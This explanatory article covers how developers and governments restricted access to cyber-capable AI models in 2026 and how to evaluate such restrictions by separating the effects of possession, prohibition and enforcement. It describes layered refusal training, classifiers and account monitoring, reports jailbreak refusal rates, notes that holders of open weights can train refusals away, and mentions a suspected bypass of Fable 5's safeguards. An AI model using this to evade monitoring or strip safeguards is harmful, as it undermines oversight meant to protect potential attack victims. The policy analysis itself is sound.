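# Evaluating restrictions on access to dangerous AI capabilities: the effects of possession, prohibition and enforcement

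## How access to dangerous AI capabilities is restricted

An access restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule or technical measure that limits who may use an AI capability or what they may use it for. Such restrictions drew wide attention in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest American developers, concluded that their newest models could find and exploit software flaws well enough to help an attacker do serious damage. Restrictions range from filters applied to every user to laws that forbid a use. Evaluating one means finding out who goes without the capability because of it and whether the restriction reduces harm.

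### Dangerous capabilities and the models that have them

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could materially help a person cause serious harm. The usual example in cybersecurity is finding a flaw that a program's makers do not know about (a zero-day) and writing code that uses it to break in (an exploit). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests by security experts in which GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser. When the browser opened a single web file, the chain broke out of the browser's protective enclosure and ran commands on the computer itself.

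OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also gets this rating if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Astra was the first model rated "Critical".

A biological example is laboratory troubleshooting, which here means telling a person with little training why an attempt to grow a virus failed and what to change. A vaccine researcher might ask the same question. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a similarly ambiguous example from cybersecurity, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or from someone planning to exploit them. When a request does not show what the user intends, a developer can refuse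 everyone who makes it or try to learn more about the user.

A developer's ability to restrict access to a model depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users send text in and get text back, and the provider can monitor, limit or end each account's use. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers set in training that make up the model, and anyone can download, run, alter and copy them. The developer can't see what users then do with the weights or take them back. It can train the model to refuse some requests before publishing it, but a user who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. Almost every restriction below therefore applies only to hosted models. In February 2026, OpenAI expected that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason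 to get its own models to defenders first.

A restriction on a hosted model also leaves the capability intact. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one model sold under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is the public version, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. On a test of general scientific work, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the small gap to tasks where the safeguards took effect.

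### The forms of restriction

The table lists the main forms of restriction from loosest to strictest. The order is approximate because a country block denies all access to the people it covers but doesn't restrict anyone else.

| Restriction | Who imposes it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters for every user | The developer | The developer, through training and automatic monitoring |
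| Identity checks | The developer | The developer, often with an outside identity-checking firm |
| Country blocks | The provider or a government | The provider, from location and payment details; sometimes internet companies, on a government's order |
| Vetted access | The developer, sometimes at a government's request | The developer, and the approved organisations over their own staff |
| Withholding the model | The developer | The developer, by keeping the weights secure |
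| Legal ban | A legislature or government | Regulators, prosecutors and courts, and any provider that the law orders to cut users off |

Refusals and filters work in layers, as OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes for Sol, the company's flagship before Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, including disguised ones. Classifiers, programs that sort text into allowed and disallowed, check the answer as the model produces it. In higher-risk cases, a classifier alarm can pause the answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation, and the system withholds the answer if that model judges it disallowed. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the account across many conversations, which may reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single exchange.

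OpenAI has published test results for the first of these layers, the model's training, using its own collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model out of its refusals). Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help and Sol refused 59%, before any filter was applied. The attempts came from testers, and real attackers may be more or less successful.

An identity check ties an account to a person. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI releases, notes that OpenAI's version uses a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processes. The check confirms who the user is but not what they intend to do. It probably helps mainly by making users easier to trace and by making it harder for banned users to return under a new name.

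Country blocks are a cruder restriction, in which a provider lists the countries it serves and turns away users whose internet address, phone number or payment card suggests they are elsewhere. Governments can also force a block, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT in 2023.

Withholding a model means giving no outsider access to it, and this has often been temporary. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened protections. Withholding depends on computer security, because one stolen copy of the weights would end it.

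Under a legal ban, the developer no longer chooses whether to restrict access. Such a ban would prohibit access to the tool itself, whereas laws against computer intrusion already prohibit attacks made with any tool. The nearest American case so far is an export control. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved.

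### Vetted access in 2026

Under vetted access, a provider gives a restricted capability only to users it has checked and approved. This form of restriction grew most visibly during the year, and three programmes show how differently it can work.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but initially withheld it from the public, giving access only to a consortium of technology companies under the name Project Glasswing (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic claimed that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own better than all but the most skilled human researchers. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits to encourage the partners to use it. Its stated aim was to give the software industry time to prepare, since such capabilities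 were not expected to stay rare for long (Willison, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. By mid-November 2026 the closed list had become more like a licensing system, in which security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two separate verification programmes. By default Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

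OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which opened in February 2026, admitted individuals from the start and sorted them into levels. In April, OpenAI added further levels for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence, with a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest. A user's level affects what they can get. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. An ordinary user who asked for a working exploit got a warning or a refusal, with an offer of help in detecting the flaw instead. An approved user got the exploit, but the model declined to run it against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, reserved for a smaller set of defenders, went ahead. OpenAI said that it had mainly trained this model to be more permissive, and that the model was hardly more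 capable than ordinary GPT-5.5.

By August OpenAI was offering two tiers under the name Daybreak. Blue, for most defenders, removes the filters around the general models. Red gives access to the specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each arrangement completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits together:

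| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The first two rows show that removing the filters changed the rate by only half a percentage point, so the model's trained refusals accounted for nearly all the blocking on these requests. Approved users can therefore have very different levels of access, and for this kind of work a Blue user could do barely more than a member of the public. OpenAI applied identity verification, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations to both tiers, and from September it required hardware security keys for individual accounts. Organisations also sign contract terms in the *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*.

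OpenAI restricted Astra in the same way, giving a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber capabilities first and planning to add Daybreak Blue users later. On 5 November the company announced a more specialised model, GPT‑6 Cyber (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, selected Daybreak Red customers got it first, and the rest of that tier was to follow over the following weeks. What the models would do still differed widely between tiers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that GPT‑6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote attacks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them.

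In the third programme, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to "a small group of trusted partners" on 26 June 2026 because the US government had asked it to. It told the government who the partners were. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 of them and that they used the models through Amazon's cloud service. In its announcement, OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, since it kept the best tools from defenders, among others, and that it expected to release the models generally within weeks. OpenAI assessed Sol as below the Critical level. It is hard to say who imposed this restriction, because the government had issued no order and OpenAI would have preferred to do without it.

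### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The request to OpenAI came while the government was still writing its procedure for such cases. On 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order asks developers to submit certain advanced models to a group of federal agencies for a voluntary review, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The review lasts up to 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier draft, and Tom's Hardware stresses that the order creates no licence and no duty to get clearance. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology were to build a classified benchmark, and a model's result on it would determine whether the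 review applied. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* says the review comes before a developer gives the model even to its trusted partners. A future project like Glasswing would therefore start after the review.

The public has still not seen the framework that puts this into practice. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, wrote that it met its 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported no change on 10 September. A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy then produced 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump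 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November the administration had declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit.

Another federal source, the small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The measures the government has added since September are also voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), six companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September that commits them to internal controls and outside audits, and on 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that is to report within 120 days.

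This secrecy makes the order's effect harder to measure. Researchers studying a rule normally need to know when it began to have an effect and on whom. But the test that determines which models the order covers is classified, and a developer that delays a release need not say whether the review was the reason.

### What to compare a restriction with

The effect of a restriction is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it even when they have full information about what happened. If cyberattacks rose in the months after Glasswing started, they might have risen faster had Anthropic released Mythos Preview to everyone. If attacks fell, better patching or a few arrests might explain the drop.

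An evaluation of Glasswing also has to specify the alternative it is using for comparison. Glasswing kept a powerful tool from a very large number of people compared with a public release without special safeguards, but it gave a whole consortium access compared with no release. A third possible comparison is a public release with filters, which Anthropic later chose for its Fable models. Critics who call Glasswing too loose and those who call it too tight may agree on all the facts but be comparing it with different alternatives.

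The alternative to the Sol preview was a general release a few weeks sooner. Any effect the preview had must come from those weeks, including whatever the 20 partners repaired during that time.

A person denied access to one model usually has alternatives, so the counterfactual should also include other developers' models. By late June, less than three months after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing while producing about a third as much text.

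### Lost access, less misuse, less harm

Discussions of whether a restriction "works" tend to confuse three outcomes: whether people lose access to the capability, whether misuse falls, and whether harm falls. These can differ widely. Suppose a provider closes the accounts of 1,000 people who were using its model to prepare attacks, and all of them permanently lose access to it. If 700 of them switch to another model that serves them just as well, the number of people misusing AI falls by 300. If 280 of those 300 would never have carried out a successful attack, the restriction has prevented successful attacks by 20 people. The provider can accurately report that it removed 1,000 users, but readers may easily mistake that figure for the number of people whose attacks were prevented.

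Most published evidence is about access to dangerous capabilities, rather than misuse or the harm that results. OpenAI's refusal and completion rates, for example, describe what an account can get out of a model under test conditions. Reports of misuse are harder to interpret. CNA reported that OpenAI said in November it was seeing more attempts to misuse its models, but a rise could mean more attackers or better detection, and a blocked user may continue on another service. Harms such as stolen data, ransom payments and hospital systems that stop working are even further removed from access, and victims seldom know which model the attacker used, if any.

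Harm and misuse also don't have to rise and fall together. Glasswing's purpose was to let defenders repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. If that succeeded, harm could fall even if just as many people tried to misuse AI, because defenders would already have fixed the targeted software. Conversely, a filter that stops some attackers but also slows the people who write patches might reduce misuse while leaving more systems open to the remaining attackers.

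## Possession, prohibition and enforcement as three separate causes

A restriction can prevent some attacks and cause others. For example, it may keep a tool from most attackers but drive the rest to places where nobody monitors them. The total effect on harm combines the attacks prevented and the attacks caused, so it doesn't show what effect each part of the restriction had.

*Assessing alternative drug control regimes* (MacCoun, Reuter and Schelling, 1996) distinguishes the harms of using a drug from those of trafficking, law enforcement and the drug's illegal status itself. The same distinctions apply to access restrictions on AI. *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime* (MacCoun and Martin, 2008) reports that the 1996 study listed nearly 50 categories of harm and argued that illegal status or its enforcement was the main source of more than half of them. Because this is a count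 of categories, it doesn't show that the law caused more than half of the total harm.

### Defining the three effects

Let Y be the amount of harm in some period, such as the number of successful attacks in a year. It depends on three things:

- r, the rule: a law or a provider's own policy on who may use the capability;
- e, the enforcement of that rule: detection, blocking and punishment;
- a, who has the capability.

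Y(r, e, a) is the harm that would occur under a given combination of r, e and a. For r and e, 0 means the situation before the restriction, including any routine monitoring the provider already did, and 1 means the restriction is in force.

The variable a stands for a set of people, not just a number, because some users do far more harm than others. MacCoun and Martin calculate total drug harm by multiplying the number of users, the amount each consumes and the average harm per dose. They note that a small group of heavy users causes a disproportionate share of the harm, which helps explain why harm from cocaine stayed high while the number of users fell.

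The rule and its enforcement also help determine who has the capability, so a is a function of both, A(r, e). Let a₀ be the people who have the capability without the restriction, and a₁ those who have it with the restriction in force. The total effect of the restriction is then Y(1, 1, a₁) − Y(0, 0, a₀).

We can split this total into three parts by changing one thing at a time. The first step replaces a₀ with a₁ while there is no rule and no enforcement, and the resulting change in harm is the effect of possession. The second step introduces the rule, and the change in harm is the effect of prohibition. The third step adds enforcement of the rule, and the change in harm is the effect of enforcement. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the three parts add up to the total.

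Under these definitions, the effect of prohibition is only part of the rule's total effect. If a rule takes the capability away from an attacker, the attacks this prevents count under possession, even though the rule caused the loss. Prohibition covers only the rule's other effects on harm, such as those from deterring people who still have the capability.

Statisticians call a variable like a, which lies between a cause and its result, a mediator. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains how to define the part of an effect that passes through a mediator. In his example, a drug causes headaches, so patients who take it also take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To isolate the aspirin's effect, he imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. The possession step likewise removes a restriction's rule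 and enforcement, but leaves the capability only with the people who would have had it under the restriction.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, attackers using an unrestricted model cause 100 incidents a year. A restriction reduces the number of people who have the model, which by itself would cut incidents to 40. The rule also leaves some defenders unsure whether their work is still legal, so they stop using the model to look for flaws even though they still have access. The flaws they would have found allow another 15 incidents.

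Enforcement then causes a net increase of 5 incidents. It stops 10 by catching the attackers, but it also pushes some users from the provider's monitored service to equally capable copies on their own computers, which leads to 15 incidents that routine monitoring would have stopped.

| Part | Difference | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Y(0, 0, a₁) − Y(0, 0, a₀) | 40 − 100 = −60 |
| Prohibition | Y(1, 0, a₁) − Y(0, 0, a₁) | 55 − 40 = +15 |
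| Enforcement | Y(1, 1, a₁) − Y(1, 0, a₁) | 60 − 55 = +5 |
| Total | Y(1, 1, a₁) − Y(0, 0, a₀) | 60 − 100 = −40 |

Reducing the number of people with the model prevented 60 incidents, but the rule and its enforcement added 20. A before-and-after comparison would show only the net fall from 100 to 60, so someone who assumed that the restriction worked only through that reduction would credit it with preventing 40 incidents.

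### Why the order of the steps matters

The parts would be the same in any order if each cause had the same effect regardless of the others. Statisticians say that two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Pearl describes an extreme case in which a drug works only with aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when given the drug. Suppose aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. If the drug comes first in the calculation, it has no effect until the aspirin is added, so the whole recovery is attributed to the aspirin, whereas if the aspirin comes first, the whole recovery is attributed to the drug.

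The effects of the invented restriction also interact. Suppose the rule comes first, while everyone still has the model. It adds 15 incidents by discouraging defenders, as before, but it also deters casual attackers who would have caused 10, so the total rises to 105. Enforcement comes next. It stops 30 incidents instead of 10 because there are more attackers to catch, but it still adds 15 by pushing users to unmonitored copies, so the total falls to 90. Reducing the number of people with the model then lowers the total to 60.

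Enforcement needs a rule to enforce, so it can't come before the rule. That leaves three possible orders:

| Order of the steps | Possession | Prohibition | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession, rule, enforcement | −60 | +15 | +5 | −40 |
| Rule, possession, enforcement | −50 | +5 | +5 | −40 |
| Rule, enforcement, possession | −30 | +5 | −15 | −40 |

Enforcement does harm in the first two orders and good in the third, although the underlying facts are the same. *Where Do the Returns to Schooling Come From?* (2025), which separates the ways education raises earnings, notes that different ways of splitting a total give different parts whenever the effect of one cause varies with the level of another. According to *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025), an effect cannot be divided uniquely between two mediators when one affects the other, because part of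 the effect passes through both.

A researcher therefore has to choose an order that fits the decision and state which order they chose. Putting possession first shows what would happen if a developer gave its model to fewer people, with no new rule. Putting it last shows how much limiting access adds once the rule and its enforcement are in place. An official deciding whether to fund more investigators needs the effect of enforcement on the people who have the capability now, which is the +5 in the first row.

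Another solution is to report the interaction separately, using the method described in *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach*. Here, the rule and its enforcement can be treated as one cause. Reducing the number of people with the model prevents 60 incidents by itself, and the rule and enforcement prevent 10 when everyone keeps the model. Together they might be expected to prevent 70, but they prevent 40. The missing 30 are incidents that either cause would have prevented alone, because the attackers would have lost the model but would otherwise have been deterred by the rule or caught by enforcement. Crediting those 30 to one cause or the other is a matter of convention that more data could not settle.

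### Hard cases

An unenforced ban has r = 1 and e = 0. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of some of the largest closed models (those with unpublished weights). Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and that BIS would normally refuse a licence except for exports to listed friendly countries. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the rule and withdrew it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

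An unenforced ban can affect harm only if people change their behaviour in response to it. For example, a cautious company might not send weights to a foreign data centre. If that kept the capability from someone, the resulting change in harm would be an effect of possession. If a defender abroad kept the weights but stopped using them for fear of the rule, the resulting change would be an effect of prohibition. If nobody reacted, both effects would be zero.

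A provider can also restrict access without a law, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to the Glasswing partners. The rule is the company's own policy, and the company enforces it through its control over accounts. Outsiders faced no new legal penalty, so prohibition probably had little effect. Almost all of the restriction's effect on attackers came from their not having the model, which counts as an effect of possession.

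The people who lose a capability may not be the ones named in the rule. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the June directive on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covered foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the company did this rather than try to separate users by nationality. A study that took a₁ from the text of the directive would wrongly assume that Americans still had the models. Resold accounts cause the opposite error, because they give access to some people whom a rule excludes. Researchers therefore have to measure a from what people can actually use.

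Some users keep access but know that the provider is watching, as Anthropic's customers do under its 30-day data retention policy. The company said that applying this policy to Fable 5 had real downsides with customers. If a user stays, their access doesn't change, so any change in their behaviour is an effect of enforcement. An attacker might hold back for fear of being caught, and a security firm with confidential code might use the model less and find fewer flaws. But a customer who leaves and has no comparable model has lost the capability, so the consequences are effects of possession.

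Someone who downloaded an open-weight model before it was banned still has it afterwards. The ban can prevent new downloads, but it can reduce harm from this person through possession only if they delete their copy or the authorities seize it. They may stop using the model because the law forbids it (an effect of prohibition) or because they fear detection (an effect of enforcement). An evaluation that treated everyone the ban covers as having lost the model would overstate the effect of possession, and the error would grow with the number of earlier downloads.

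The nearest recent parallel involves computing power. Under a US rule issued in November 2026, companies that already rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese customers, among others, have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)). The rule can therefore apply to chips that a company already owns. However, a file on a private computer is much harder to find than a data centre, which is a large building with customers and records.

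That rule also covers the last case, a person who can rent a capability but has no copy of it. For estimating harm, they have the capability for as long as they can use it, so they belong in *a*, even though in ordinary speech they don't possess it. The difference between renting and owning matters for enforcement, as it does with hosted and open-weight models.

American export law developed around shipped goods and is poorly suited to rented computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. A Chinese company that couldn't buy certain chips could therefore rent the same chips in a data centre outside China. The think tank IAPS calculates from reported rentals, in *Remote Access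 Security Act (RASA)*, that this could increase China's access to advanced computing power by at least 60 percent in 2026. A study that counted only chips inside China would overestimate how much the export ban reduced access. The November rule requires a licence when a data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

The same ambiguity affected the June directive. IAPS found it unclear whether the government's letter covered people who used the models remotely without receiving the weights. Anthropic evidently assumed that it did, since it shut off the service. If the letter had covered only the weights, Anthropic could have complied without disconnecting anyone, and almost everyone would have kept the same capability.

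### Rules and enforcement that arrive together

A researcher would need to observe the rule without enforcement, or people losing a capability without the rule or enforcement, to estimate the three effects separately. But a new rule usually comes with the means to enforce it. Anthropic received the June directive at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was disabling the models. In the invented example, an observer would know the figures 100 and 60 but could not work out the intermediate figures, 40 and 55.

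Comparison with a second country that had the same rule but never enforced it would not isolate the effect of enforcement. More people there would keep the model, so the difference in harm between the two countries would reflect both enforcement and who has the capability.

Confounding adds to the problem. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so they move together even if neither affects the other. For example, a government worried about cyberattacks might restrict AI models and pay hospitals to update their software in the same month. The updates could then account for a fall in attacks that people credit to the restriction.

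Public health researchers are familiar with the problem of separating a law's effects from those of enforcement. Florida introduced a law on pain clinics while also using other policies and enforcement measures against clinics that sold opioid prescriptions freely. *Regulating quasi-legal markets* therefore repeated its analysis without Florida to check whether that state was driving the results. This is a reasonable check on an average across many states, but it can't separate the effects of the law and enforcement within Florida. It also requires other states with similar laws, and the June directive has no comparable cases because it was the first known US export control on a particular frontier model.

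Statistical adjustment can help separate the effects of policies that overlap only partly. The review *Strengthening tobacco control research* warns that adjusting for policies that usually occur together makes estimates less precise, because few places have one policy without the other. It mentions evaluating whole clusters of policies as an alternative, but this does not estimate each policy's separate effect.

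Enforcement is also harder to record than law. *Patterns, clusters, and transitions in U.S. state ENDS policy implementation*, a study of e-cigarette rules, acknowledges that enforcement varies between and within states in ways its data couldn't capture. AI providers have detailed records of their own enforcement, but outsiders see mostly what the companies choose to publish.

No experiment alone can measure the 40 in the example, which is the harm that would occur if the people who have the model under the restriction had it in a world with no restriction. Researchers can identify those people only by imposing the restriction, and then they can no longer observe what would have happened without it. Similarly, Pearl points out that nobody can tell how much aspirin one of his untreated patients would have taken with the drug except by treating them. Researchers therefore have to estimate the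 missing figure using assumptions about people's behaviour. Randomisation can estimate a simpler quantity, the effect of monitoring on people who keep access. If a provider left every account open and chose at random which ones to monitor closely, the difference in misuse would show this effect, at least if the other users didn't react to the monitoring too.

### Enforcement that responds to misuse

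Police usually send more officers to areas where crime is rising, and AI providers have similar reasons to tighten controls when they see more attacks. This can make effective enforcement look harmful. For example, a provider might expect 200 attacks from one region and 80 from another. If strict enforcement prevents 50 attacks from the first region and nothing changes in the second, there will still be 150 attacks from the first and 80 from the second. A simple comparison of the two regions would then suggest that enforcement causes attacks.

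A before-and-after comparison can also overstate the effect of a provider's action. If the provider acts after a month with unusually many attacks, attacks will probably fall the next month even if the action has no effect, because unusual months are seldom followed by equally unusual ones.

Historical studies of other prohibitions have the same weakness. Miron found in *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* that homicide rose with the enforcement of prohibition, but he needed additional evidence to argue that enforcement was the cause. For AI, the June directive is a clear case of a restriction that responded to a perceived danger. Anthropic understood that the government had acted because it believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If attacks had risen during the suspension, the weakness in the safeguards might have caused both the suspension and the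 rise.

Researchers can therefore learn most from changes in enforcement that happen for reasons unrelated to misuse. For instance, a provider might tighten its checks on a date set by contract months earlier, or lose its monitoring for a week because of a technical fault.

### Whether policymakers need the parts

A policymaker might object that only the total matters. If incidents fell from 100 to 60, the restriction prevented 40, and it makes little difference to the victims which part was responsible.

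This is correct when the choice is between keeping the whole restriction and abolishing it. Pearl makes a similar point about his drug, whose total effect is the right measure for deciding whether it benefits patients who will go on taking aspirin as they do now. Doctors need to know the drug's effect at different levels of aspirin when they must decide whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment. *Gaps in the Evidence on Population Interventions to Reduce Consumption of Sugars* similarly says that knowing what each component of a health programme does may be unnecessary if the whole programme stays in place, but that removing a component calls for caution.

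Most decisions about access restrictions involve changing part of a restriction. In the invented example, rewriting the rule so that defenders know their work is legal could prevent up to 15 incidents a year without changing access or enforcement. Readers can identify this option from the separate effects, but not from the total of −40.

The separate effects can also mislead, because enforcement helps determine who has the capability. Abolishing enforcement would remove the 5 incidents it adds, reducing the total from 60 to 55, but it would also let some of the excluded attackers regain access. If they caused 20 incidents, the total would be 75. The policymaker would do better to look for a form of enforcement that drives fewer people to unmonitored copies.

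Knowing the separate effects also helps in judging whether a result will hold elsewhere. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause clots, so its total effect depends on how many women in a population would otherwise become pregnant, even though its direct biological effect is the same everywhere. Similarly, the 60 incidents prevented by reducing possession depend on excluded people having no good substitute. In a country where a comparable open-weight model was already in wide use, that figure might be close to zero, but the rule could still discourage defenders and add 15 incidents, so that it increased harm overall.

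People's reactions to a rule are less stable than the biology of blood clots, so the parts may also differ between countries. A policymaker can still use the parts to decide what to check before copying a restriction, such as whether attackers have substitutes and how many defenders rely on the model.

The objection is stronger where data are scarce. A fairly precise estimate of the total may be a better guide than estimates of the three parts that rest on guesses about situations nobody has observed. But a policymaker who has only the total should not use it as evidence about one part, for instance by citing a fall in incidents as a reason to spend more on enforcement.

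## How research on drugs and guns tried to separate the effects

Researchers who study illegal drugs have argued for decades about whether the drugs or the laws against them do more harm. Some tried to settle the question by comparing measures of enforcement with homicide rates. Guns came into the argument as the rival explanation for why some countries have far more homicides than others.

### Sorting harms by their source

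In a 1996 study described by MacCoun and Martin, MacCoun, Reuter and Schelling classified each category of harm by who mainly bears it and what mainly causes it. The categories range from the cost of police and courts to lower property values near drug markets, and some, such as lost personal liberty, have no obvious unit of measurement. In every category, people other than the user bore some of the harm.

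Choosing one main cause for each harm is partly a matter of judgement. In a review for the Independent Institute, Miron reports that a later book by MacCoun and Reuter attributes part of the spread of HIV to restrictions on clean needles, which prohibition brought about. But injecting drugs is also a cause, and many of these infections would not happen if either the injecting or the restrictions were absent. MacCoun and colleagues offered their framework as an aid to debate and acknowledged that comparing drug policies objectively was difficult.

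Goldstein and colleagues classified a single harm in more detail. They used police reports to decide why each homicide in a sample of New York City precincts had happened during six months of 1988, at the height of the crack epidemic. Donohue, Ewing and Peloquin (2011), in *Rethinking America's Illegal Drug Policy*, give the results:

| Main cause of the homicide | Share |
|---|---|
| Disputes and other violence in the drug trade | 39.1% |
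| Effects of a drug on someone's behaviour | 7.5% |
| Crimes committed to pay for drugs | 1.9% |
| More than one of these | 4.1% |
| Not related to drugs | 47.4% |

The drug trade accounted for about five times as many killings as intoxication did. This is good evidence that cocaine use was not the main problem, at least in New York in that year. The comparison doesn't show how many of the victims would have lived if cocaine had been legal, since some of the killers might have killed over something else. It also can't separate the effects of the law from those of its enforcement, because every precinct had both.

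Dutch cannabis policy comes closer to changing one thing at a time. The Netherlands first reduced the penalties for cannabis, starting in 1976, and later tolerated its sale in shops. MacCoun and Reuter (1997), in *Interpreting Dutch Cannabis Policy*, concluded that lower penalties had little effect on the number of users, but that this number grew with commercial access. In his review, Miron objects that a change in attitudes could have caused both the softer policy and the rise in use, and that people may be more willing to admit using cannabis once it is tolerated. The Dutch figures also measure use, so they are weak evidence about harm.

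### Why enforcement might cause violence

Miron argues in *Drug Prohibition and Violence* that people in an illegal trade are more likely to use force because dealers can't sue customers who don't pay and rival sellers can't win customers from each other by advertising.

He thinks a ban alone needn't produce much violence. Federal drug bans were in force in the 1940s and 1950s, when there was far less homicide than in the later decades of the century, and Western European countries have drug laws similar to America's but much less violence. He concludes that the amount of violence depends mainly on how hard the authorities enforce the ban.

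He gives two main reasons. The first is that most bans have exceptions, which strict enforcement narrows. For several years after the United States banned opiates, doctors could still supply them to addicts, and during Alcohol Prohibition (1920–1933) people could legally make small amounts of alcohol at home. When the authorities remove such exceptions, more of the trade moves to sellers who can't use the courts.

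The second reason is that arrests disrupt arrangements that limit violence. Suppliers may agree to divide a city between them, but if the police arrest one, the others may fight over his territory. Customers who lose a dealer they trusted have to find a new one, which leads to more disputes. Miron adds that police who work on drug cases have less time for other crimes, and that enforcement raises drug prices, which may lead some users to rob people.

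If this is right, homicide should rise with enforcement even when the law stays the same. Testing this prediction requires a measure of enforcement separate from the law.

### A century of American homicide

Miron's 1999 study used annual national figures from 1900 to 1995. It measured enforcement with an index of federal spending per person, adjusted for inflation. According to Donohue and colleagues, the index counted only the one or two agencies or laws that, at any given time, dealt exclusively with alcohol or drug prohibition.

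Homicide was higher in years when the index was higher. The relationship remained when Miron controlled for the age of the population, the incarceration rate, economic conditions, gun availability and the death penalty. With these controls, he estimated how homicide varied with enforcement among years that were alike in these respects.

In a regression that controlled only for a time trend, the coefficient on the index was 139.2. Adding the population's age structure reduced it to 90.1. Donohue and colleagues plot the index in hundreds of 1992 dollars per person. In those units, the smaller coefficient means that each extra dollar of spending per person was associated with about 0.9 more homicides per 100,000 people, which is large compared with the American rate of about 7 in 2001.

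The index has two weaknesses as a measure of enforcement. It leaves out state spending, which by some estimates exceeds federal spending. It also rose and fell with the law in the years around Alcohol Prohibition, because the federal government had no alcohol ban to enforce before 1920 or after 1933. Alcohol consumption fell during the ban too. The ban, its enforcement and the number of people who had alcohol all changed together, so the estimate for the whole century mixes their effects.

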